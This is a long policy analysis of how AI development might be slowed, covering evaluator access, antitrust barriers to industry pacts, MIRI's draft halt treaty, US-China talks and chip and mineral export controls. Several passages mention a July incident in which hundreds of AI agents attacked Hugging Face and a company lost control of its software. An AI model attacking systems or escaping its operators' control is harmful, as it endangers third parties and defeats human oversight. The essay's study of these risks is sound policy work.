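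METR's record so far shows that outside evaluators can discover and report findings unfavourable to an AI company, but that the company still has considerable control over what the public can check. METR's investigation of the July incident raised the count of attacking agents from one or two to hundreds, which reflected badly on OpenAI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment.

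Karpf's strongest argument is about enforcement, and Amodei partly concedes it by asking for a law. But a law would take time. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven bills, including one that would require outside audits, had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by 17 September. In the meantime, companies could sign contracts that they couldn't cancel for several years and that let evaluators publish. That would reduce the problem of revocable access, but not the problem of pay.

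Another difficulty would arise if the same evaluator worked inside several companies. Each company would want to know whether its rivals were keeping their commitments, but an evaluator who shared details of a rival's plans would reveal trade secrets and might help the companies coordinate illegally. It would be safest for the evaluator to report only whether each commitment had been kept, which requires commitments precise enough for a yes or no answer.

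### Why a pact to slow down may be illegal

A company may slow down on its own, as Anthropic did when it delayed pretraining its next model. Agreements among rivals to slow down raise legal problems under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Someone challenging a slowdown would therefore have to show that the companies had agreed to it and that the restraint was unreasonable.

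By 21 September, a lawsuit was accusing the four labs of coordinating to slow AI development, at the possible expense of paying subscribers, as AP reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). (SpaceXAI is Musk's xAI.) Companies can make similar decisions at about the same time without having agreed to do so, and publicly endorsing a slower pace is poor evidence of a secret deal. But Altman had told *Fortune* that he would not announce in advance any "private discussions", which a plaintiff's lawyer would certainly ask about.

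If there was an agreement, its form would affect how courts judged it. Courts condemn some kinds almost automatically, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against any benefits to competition. A pact to delay better models looks rather like a limit on output, because subscribers would pay the same price for a worse product. The Justice Department has treated slower innovation as the harm before. In 1969 it sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled.

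The companies would reply that their purpose was safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* in 1978. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Court held that the rule of reason does not allow a defence that competition itself is harmful. It made no exception for public safety, because it thought that exempting potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act.

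The argument for pacing is uncomfortably close to the engineers'. Amodei writes that a commercial race to the bottom makes AI's risks more acute, meaning that competition makes the product more dangerous. He may well be right, but under the 1978 ruling that is an argument to put to Congress rather than to a court.

Much other cooperation is easier to defend under antitrust law. Companies that share warnings about attacks, or agree on how to test models, can say they are giving customers a better product. Huang said when he signed the Accord that "safety is how trust is earned", and a lawyer defending common standards would make a similar argument. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the debate over an antitrust exemption has made it seem that companies can do less safety work together than they already can.

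Antitrust penalties are serious even for very rich companies, because successful plaintiffs recover three times their losses. Suppose 10 million subscribers paid $20 a month and a court found that a pact had made the service worth 5 percent less for a year. Their losses would be $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million. Businesses spend far more than individual subscribers do, so their claims could be much larger. Plaintiffs would have trouble proving how good the models would have been without the pact. Executives also have to consider that price-fixing and similar agreements can be crimes.

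### What an exemption or supervision would change

Trump's signature on the Accord does not solve this problem. In a 1940 case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials who know of an illegal agreement, or even encourage it, cannot make it lawful without authority from Congress. The companies would need one of four more formal kinds of protection:

| Route | Protection from federal lawsuits | Protection from private lawsuits | Who sets the pace |
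|---|---|---|---|
| Letter or guidance from the antitrust agencies | In practice, while the agency keeps to it | None | The companies |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Yes, within its terms | Yes, within its terms | The companies, within limits Congress sets |
| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | A defence in court | A defence in court | The companies, under federal supervision |
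| Law that binds each company directly | The companies need no agreement | The companies need no agreement | The government |

The Defense Production Act already lets the federal government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence. The Act might suit an agreement about AI that can hack, but the administration would have to want one.

An antitrust exemption would have to be broad to cover a general slowdown. In August, *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill to protect legitimate cooperation on AI security risks, which would most naturally cover sharing information about threats. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill. The companies have since asked Congress and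 federal regulators for a much broader one to allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration dismissed this request as "moat-digging", or keeping competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Antitrust specialists are almost as sceptical. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected their views in mid-November, when an antitrust exemption was still only an idea under discussion. Most opposed an exemption but said official guidance would be useful. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another argued that if agencies let safety benefits offset harm to competition, they would soon have to weigh every other social goal too. At least one contributor was open to an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination without one would be a slippery slope.

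Guidance would be the quickest route, since the Justice Department can issue a business review letter without waiting for Congress. But in such a letter the department only says whether it intends to sue, so a letter would not have stopped September's private lawsuit. No American measure would bind the European Union, where most of these companies also sell. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required.

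AI companies can consistently ask for both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. A law that set a speed limit for every company would make an exemption unnecessary, but a company that expected Congress to take years could reasonably want permission to coordinate in the meantime. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*), and *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. A better objection is that an exemption would let companies decide how much competition their customers get. If Congress can pass anything, a direct limit would be safer, because courts and voters could see who had chosen it.

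### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but argues that each of his proposals benefits Anthropic. He argues that if the government required every company to test and audit as Anthropic already does, Anthropic would have to change least. Amodei also thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and Karpf considers Anthropic the leader now. Karpf would prefer aggressive enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission to rules that the industry has helped to write. He credits the aggressive approach to the commission's former chair, Lina Khan.

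Whether a slowdown favours the leading company depends on how it works. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another. If both go at half speed, the follower needs six months to reach the leader's present position, so the leader can profit from its advantage for twice as long. If both must instead stop at the same level of capability, the follower catches up completely. On commercial grounds alone, a leader should prefer speed limits and a follower should prefer a common capability limit. The companies' positions roughly fit this pattern, with Anthropic proposing speed limits and OpenAI proposing common capability limits.

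This is suspicious, but it doesn't prove bad faith. Anthropic has sound technical objections to the perplexity measure OpenAI suggested. The 14-day wait it has adopted also applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it mainly constrains whichever company is ahead. And if the race is as dangerous as Amodei believes, a slowdown that enriched Anthropic could still be worthwhile. The capture argument is a good reason to let someone else write the rules, but a weaker reason to have no rules.

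Amodei replies that a responsible company at the front can get the others to follow its example, which he calls a "race to the top". Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this theory. But admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than a year of slower progress, and talented researchers may be less keen to join a company that has chosen to fall behind. Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

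Companies that stayed out of a voluntary pact could also undermine it. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, and neither did any Chinese developer. If the members of a pact went at half speed, an outsider six months behind would catch up in a year, and it could recruit their impatient customers and researchers along the way. Outsiders would gain more if the members slowed further, and members would start to leave once they saw an outsider catching up. A federal law could bind the American outsiders and remove the need for an agreement that the Sherman Act might forbid, but it would not bind Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai.

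## Agreements between governments

A government can bind every developer on its territory without their consent, and its own antitrust law doesn't prevent this. It has no such power over developers abroad, so to cover both Anthropic and Moonshot, the United States and China would have to make an agreement or pass matching laws. By early December 2026, they had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents. The boldest private proposal would stop the race altogether, and there are very few proposals for anything between that and what the two governments have agreed.

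### The MIRI draft

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries joined later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without binding anyone else, the next-closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The researchers expect the two countries to have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else.

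MIRI's *Summary* of the fifteen articles lists the draft's limits on training. The last column shows how long 16 Nvidia H100 chips would take to reach each limit at 40 percent of their top speed. A cluster of that size is the largest that owners could keep outside monitored facilities.

| Computing used | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 18 days |
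| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and can stop the run | 18 days to 5 years |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | 6 months |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | 5 years |

Post-training is the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text, including reinforcement learning. It needs its own limit because companies could otherwise keep improving models they already own that took far more than 10^24 operations to train. A limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would not prevent this. But the 16-chip rule protects the post-training limit poorly, because someone with two ordinary servers could break it in six months, compared with five years for the main cap.

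The cap is deliberately low, because setting it too high could be disastrous. DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much computing as the cap allows, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times as much, so nobody could train a new frontier model under the cap. A developer could probably still train something better than the original GPT-4, though, because methods have improved. If the same amount of computing achieves three times as much each year, 10^24 operations now achieve about what 6 × 10^25 did when GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

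That improvement is also why the draft restricts research. If the improvement continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider both impractical and wrong. Progress can also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A quite different approach to AI might need few chips. The draft therefore covers research on more efficient AI chips, on ways of making them, on training across scattered sites, and on methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Officials would ban some of this work and supervise the rest.

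People could still legally use existing models, and developers could build narrow systems for medical diagnosis, scientific discovery, self-driving cars and industrial automation. The treaty's technical staff could also authorise special training runs for safety or medicine.

The exception for industrial automation matters a lot for the balance between regions. Scher and colleagues are mainly worried about losing control of a superintelligence, so their treaty sets no limits on robots, factories or power stations. A country could obey every threshold and still automate its industry with existing models and new narrow ones. If those models were good enough to start an industrial explosion, the treaty would not stop that country from outgrowing the rest.

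An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by unanimous decision. Under it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, review research and test new models to see whether the thresholds were still low enough. Its director-general could change a threshold in an emergency, but only for thirty days unless the council agreed. Either council member could veto the body's decisions, so one government could block a tighter limit that the other thought urgent. Members would review the treaty every three years.

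A country could leave the agreement with twelve months' notice, compared with three months under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year, the other countries could make sure that the departing country didn't keep the means to build superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate. But a government leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to give up its chips first.

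The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could end once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success, experts agreed that their methods worked, and governments had strong controls on misuse. They also suggest a single AI project under global monitoring. Leaders might also want answers to unemployment and concentrated power.

Alignment researchers would probably struggle to build that record during the halt. They could study existing models and train small ones, but a method that works on those might fail on a superhuman system, and they would have no such system to test it on. A single monitored project that slowly approached higher capabilities would help, but the United States and China would have to agree on who ran it. Either country could also prolong the halt by refusing to change the treaty.

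### Objections to a halt

Scher and colleagues admit that their plan carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, since it puts AI chips under central control and has officials track researchers. They argue that the present course is worse because a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and between one and ten people might then control it. They propose to reduce the risk of abuse by keeping each authority narrow, sharing control among countries and publishing what officials do.

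This is a good answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less convincing for someone who thinks it is decades away, because the surveillance would begin long before the danger it is meant to prevent. It also does little for people outside the United States and China, who would live under limits those two countries had set. A government that already wanted to watch its scientists would gain an internationally approved reason to do so.

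The halt would also give up whatever benefits more capable AI might bring, and it would hurt industry and financial markets. Scher and colleagues accept these losses because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction intolerable. They point out that nuclear regulators act on risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. But whether a halt would save lives overall depends partly on its length. If we make the extreme assumption that superhuman AI would end all death as soon as it arrived, each year of delay would lead to the deaths of about 0.75 percent of the people alive. A halt that completely removed a 10 percent extinction risk would then have to end within about 13 years to save more of the people now alive than it lost. With realistic expectations of medical progress, it could last much longer, and longer still if future generations count. Someone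 who puts the risk at 1 percent would conclude that a halt of several decades does more harm than good, unless they expected only modest medical gains or gave future generations considerable weight.

A shorter pause might be enough if AI could do the alignment research itself, but Scher and colleagues doubt that it could, because early systems might not be good enough and better ones might be too dangerous to rely on. Since they wrote, AI has taken over a much larger share of research at the leading companies, so there is less reason to doubt its ability. The danger is a greater concern after the July attack on Hugging Face, since a company would be unwise to let agents like those involved judge whether their successors were safe.

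Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but argue that theirs is necessary because a limit on computing alone would fail. They cite the American doctrine that information about nuclear weapons is "born secret", meaning classified from the moment anyone produces it. That precedent is weaker than they suggest. In 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It won a temporary order, then dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. There are far more AI researchers than there were bomb designers, and they have already published most of their field. A ban could probably keep large companies from using a new method openly, which would slow progress, but it would be much worse at keeping the idea secret.

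Scher and colleagues concede the objection about political feasibility more fully than any other. They wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the risk, perhaps after a crisis or a near miss, and they propose reaching the full treaty in stages. The two governments would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure lines between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, tell each other about their most capable systems, and give notice of major training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that.

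### What Trump and Xi agreed

Official talks on AI between the United States and China began in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side of the Biden-era dialogue and treated it as a matter of national security, while China treated it more as one part of keeping the whole relationship stable.

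After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) reported that he and Xi had agreed to hold government talks on AI. *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026) described the talks, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as the first official ones devoted only to AI since Trump returned to office. They took place in September during the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

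Putting trade negotiators in charge makes the channel fairly stable because they meet often, as a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai pointed out in May. The commentary also expected the talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls. The drawback is that AI safety now depends on the trade relationship. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and if a dispute over tariffs or chips halted the trade talks, the AI talks might stop too.

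Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written that day, reported that the summit had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet with two commitments on AI, and the Chinese State Council released its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

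| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text kept "AI", as did Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The difference probably has no practical effect, because the American government now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI in general. But the American name could mislead American readers into thinking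 that the two presidents had agreed on something specific to superhuman AI.

Neither version defines an incident, requires governments to report one, or sets a deadline for reporting. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would tell the other.

Bessent described part of the agenda on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". The channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. He added that nobody should have illusions about the differences between the two countries. Trump had said in September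 that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Nothing in this agenda limits AI development. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reported that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI down. China has proposed a broader discussion. According to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi proposed on 23 October that the two countries discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", but he didn't suggest what the rules should be.

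### Shenzhen and after

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They talked for an hour amid new friction over American restrictions on AI chips, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The article mentions neither the incident channel nor a session of the AI dialogue. The exchange due in November may have taken place at a lower level, but the leaders' meeting provides no evidence of it.

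BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders had agreed to establish such guardrails. According to the report, Trump also said that they had discussed superintelligence, with strong interest on both sides, but not what the word meant. The report gives no terms for the guardrails, and Xinhua's account mentions nothing similar. Without a text, this is not enough to count as a commitment. Even if the report is accurate, the leaders were far from limiting superintelligence, because they had not settled what it means.

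So far, the channel is also only a promise. Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. No alert thresholds or duties have been published either.

The United States and the Soviet Union took years to add reporting duties to their hotline. Their 1963 agreement specified the circuits and equipment and made each government responsible for getting messages promptly to its leader, but it didn't require either side to send any. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, and to announce some missile launches in advance. In 1987 they agreed to set up permanent centres to handle such messages. An AI agreement could copy the 1971 approach almost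 directly. Each side could promise to report any AI agent that attacks computers in the other's territory, within a set number of hours of finding out, and to announce training runs above a certain size.

Such a duty could have mattered if OpenAI's agents had broken into a hospital network in Shanghai in July instead of attacking Hugging Face. Chinese investigators would have traced the attack to American computers and might reasonably have suspected an American agency. A prompt warning from Washington could have prevented retaliation. But OpenAI would have had to notice the attack and tell the government, and officials would have had to admit to a rival that an American company had lost control of its software. Without a firm duty to report, officials might well have waited to see whether anyone noticed.

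A hotline also depends on the other side being willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart and Beijing declined. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) gives some weight to analysts who valued the summit's working groups even though the summit produced no major breakthrough. That may be justified, because officials who already know each other are more likely to answer a call.

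But even an excellent alert system would not change what either country in the two-country game gains by racing. It might lower the chance that an accident leads to war and, over time, make each side a little more confident of the other's good faith. A country could still report every incident within the hour and deploy superhuman AI in its laboratories, factories and armed forces as fast as it liked. The two governments have promised a line of communication, which is one part of MIRI's second stage, but have skipped the promise about critical infrastructure that was supposed to come first.

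### Wider routes

Britain has proposed a compact on AI for the G20, which brings together 19 large countries, the European Union and the African Union. The group includes both leading AI powers and most of the world economy, but it adopts declarations by consensus and they have no legal force. The most reluctant member would therefore limit what a compact could say, and each government would choose how much of it to put into law. Trump hosts the next summit in Miami in December, where he and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. Trump's reluctance about guardrails makes a numerical limit unlikely there.

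The United Nations moves more slowly but includes nearly every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all governments. The resolution confines both to non-military uses of AI. The panel summarises evidence but may not prescribe policy, and neither body can impose limits. They could still help reduce the disagreement about risk that keeps the race going, since a government that puts the chance of disaster at 1 percent might listen to a panel that included its own scientists. The American government is unlikely to accept UN bodies with more power than this. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

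Two public appeals from 2025 call for much firmer commitments. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly that September, urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". Its examples include giving AI control of nuclear weapons, but it leaves governments to choose the red lines. Such red lines are easier to accept than a cap on capability, because a government gives up only uses that it probably doesn't want anyway, but for the same reason they would do less to slow a race. With less than a month left, nothing in the texts from Washington and Shenzhen would meet the call. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covers only one of the call's examples and has no enforcement.

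The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". MIRI's draft lacks the second condition and would let two governments decide when to resume. Requiring public buy-in gives ordinary people a say, which partly answers the objection about concentrated power. But the statement does not specify who would measure either condition, or how anyone would recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded, so its supporters may still disagree about most of what a treaty would contain.

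Senator Bernie Sanders has called for Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Such a law would be binding only in the United States. It would cover a large part of the industry, including the leading companies, but they are only months ahead, so Bessent's objection to slowing down unilaterally applies fully to it.

Congress could meet that objection by passing a ban that took effect only when China adopted a matching ban and inspectors could check compliance. The United States would then give up nothing in advance. Such a law would also make an American offer more believable to the Chinese government.

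### Two powers, a coalition or everyone

These routes differ in how quickly they could produce a limit, whom it would cover and who would accept it.

| | United States and China | Coalition of democracies | Universal treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Possibly months, if both leaders want it | Months to years | Perhaps a decade |
| Coverage | The two leading countries | Most AI chips and the factories that make them, but no Chinese developer | Every country that joins |
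| Time before an outsider catches up | Perhaps two years | Three to six months | No outsider if all join |
| Legitimacy | Weak in other countries | Good among members, poor in China | Strongest |

Rival powers can reach an agreement quickly when they limit it to what they can already verify. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took only ten days to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and it took effect that October. Years of earlier talks had failed because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections for underground tests. The negotiators left those tests out and banned the ones that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. But such a deal can leave gaps. The arms race continued with underground tests, and France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until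 1980.

An AI deal on the same pattern would start with whatever needs the least trust. The two countries could notify each other of their largest training runs, which take place in data centres that satellites can see. Or they could cap training runs at 10^27 FLOP, which is much easier to verify than MIRI's 10^24. Either measure would leave out research, small clusters and the use of existing models, so it would slow the race less than its supporters would want. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate. A president can avoid this with an executive agreement, but the next president can abandon it, and Beijing would take that into account.

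A coalition of democracies would agree on inspections more easily, because its members already share intelligence and their companies have endorsed a slower pace. It would also control the supply of the most advanced chips. The existing model for such a coalition is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the European Union signed in 2024. The convention protects human rights and democracy, but it lets members exempt national security and sets no limit on AI capability. Tighter chip controls might give a coalition more time than its present lead over China provides, but Beijing would see them as an attempt to contain China and might respond by spending more on its own chips.

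A universal treaty would be the fairest agreement and would leave the fewest places to evade the rules, but it would probably come too late. Governments began serious negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980, finished in 1992 and brought it into force in 1997. Talks on autonomous weapons under a UN convention began in 2014 and had produced no treaty by the end of 2025. A treaty that took this long would come after superhuman AI even if forecasts that put it before 2028 are wrong by several years.

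Only a deal that includes both the United States and China seems able to cover the main developers in time, so it makes sense to start there, even though it would be the least legitimate of the three. The two governments would then have perhaps two years to bring in everyone else before another developer caught up. Other governments would be more willing to join if they got something in return. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. MIRI's draft similarly offers access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

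China has already begun to build its own support, forming AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July (Asia Times, 2026). These countries may be more interested in cheap access to good models than in limits on superhuman ones, and they would have reason to resent a cap that two richer, more advanced powers had agreed on after building their own systems. Giving a few of them seats on the Executive Council would slow its decisions, which must be unanimous, but might persuade the rest that the limits were not just a way to keep them behind.

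## What can be done about a country that stays outside

Some governments may refuse to join an agreement on any terms, and how much pressure members could put on them depends on which governments they are. If the United States and China both joined, a holdout would struggle to get advanced chips, because those two countries and America's partners make nearly all of them. If either stayed outside, it would already have chips, researchers and nuclear weapons, and the members would have much less to threaten it with. Most of the evidence on pressure comes from this harder case, since the United States and China have been restricting each other's supplies for years.

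### Chips and the machines that make them

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. In December 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended the rules to more chipmaking equipment and to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its most advanced lithography machines.

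The United States both loosened and tightened its chip export policy in 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) let exporters apply to sell China chips about as good as Nvidia's H200, an improved H100. One condition is that, for each product, the seller may ship to China and Macau at most half of what it ships to American customers.

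*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that Chinese AI companies were legally renting Nvidia chips abroad. In November the bureau moved to restrict these rentals. Suppliers now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. That many could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 38 days, or one the size of DeepSeek's R1 in about five months.

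The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. Countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties such as import restrictions, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

A chip embargo takes a long time to have much effect, because installed chips keep working for years. Suppose a holdout has as much computing power as its rivals and then can't get any more. If the rivals' computing power doubles every nine months, the holdout will have a quarter as much as they do after eighteen months. But if better methods triple what a chip can achieve each year, the holdout will still make progress with its old chips. An embargo is therefore good at keeping a holdout behind countries that are still expanding their computing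 power, but much worse at protecting countries that have stopped.

The controls seem to have slowed China. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* reports that China's leading developers have repeatedly called limited computing a core constraint. In an analysis published by the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Feith cites an estimate that Huawei's AI chips for 2026 will provide only 1 to 2 percent as much computing as American production. But the best Chinese model was only about three months behind in early December. That is a small lead given that the United States has received about seven times as much computing, though it might have been smaller without the controls.

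Smuggling has helped China keep up. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of the country's AI computing. Epoch used two methods. The first started with the nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents described in indictments and press investigations, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each seemed to sell. The medians were fairly close, at about 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, but both methods rely on guesses about what investigators missed. In the first, Epoch's central guess was that investigators catch a quarter of the trade, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent.

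Trade statistics also suggest large-scale smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At about a kilowatt per chip, that is roughly 1.5 million H100s, which is near the top of Epoch's range, though the estimate also covers most of 2026.

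Stricter rules can quickly affect companies that want to obey the law. Nanos and colleagues report that within weeks of the November rule, Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. Catching smugglers takes longer. In October the owner of a Californian server business was under arrest over an alleged $300 million of shipments, but *5G CATS* (2026) points out that investigators in such cases reconstruct the route from paperwork months or years later.

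Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a few holdouts might be manageable, but that restraint could become unworkable everywhere if they had enough untracked chips. Barnett, who works at MIRI, proposes selling chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections. Small buyers would rent computing instead of owning chips, because a data centre's owner can cut off a tenant at once, whereas nobody can recall a chip after it is sold. An embargo also has to come early, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a handful can run it afterwards.

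### Minerals

China's mineral controls have often followed American restrictions. China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023. In December 2024, the day after the United States announced its new limits on memory and chipmaking equipment, China banned exports of both metals to the United States. It added licence requirements for seven rare earths in April 2025, during a tariff dispute, and announced much broader controls that October.

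| Introduced | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the United States | On hold until 27 January 2027, except for military buyers |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths, including two used in strong magnets | In force |
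| October 2025 | Five more rare earths, processing technology, and foreign goods made with Chinese rare earths | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

China suspended its new rare-earth controls for a year and has now extended the suspension by two months (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). It did the same with its export controls on gallium and germanium (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). The April 2025 licensing requirements have stayed in force throughout, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). They cover dysprosium and terbium, which magnet makers add so that motors can run at high temperatures.

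Mineral controls can hurt much sooner than chip controls, because factories use up materials and often keep only small stocks. In May 2025, a month after China began requiring export licences, its exports of rare-earth magnets were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford shut a car plant in Chicago for a week because it had run short of magnets. China's broader October controls won it a concession before they had fully taken effect. In November the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

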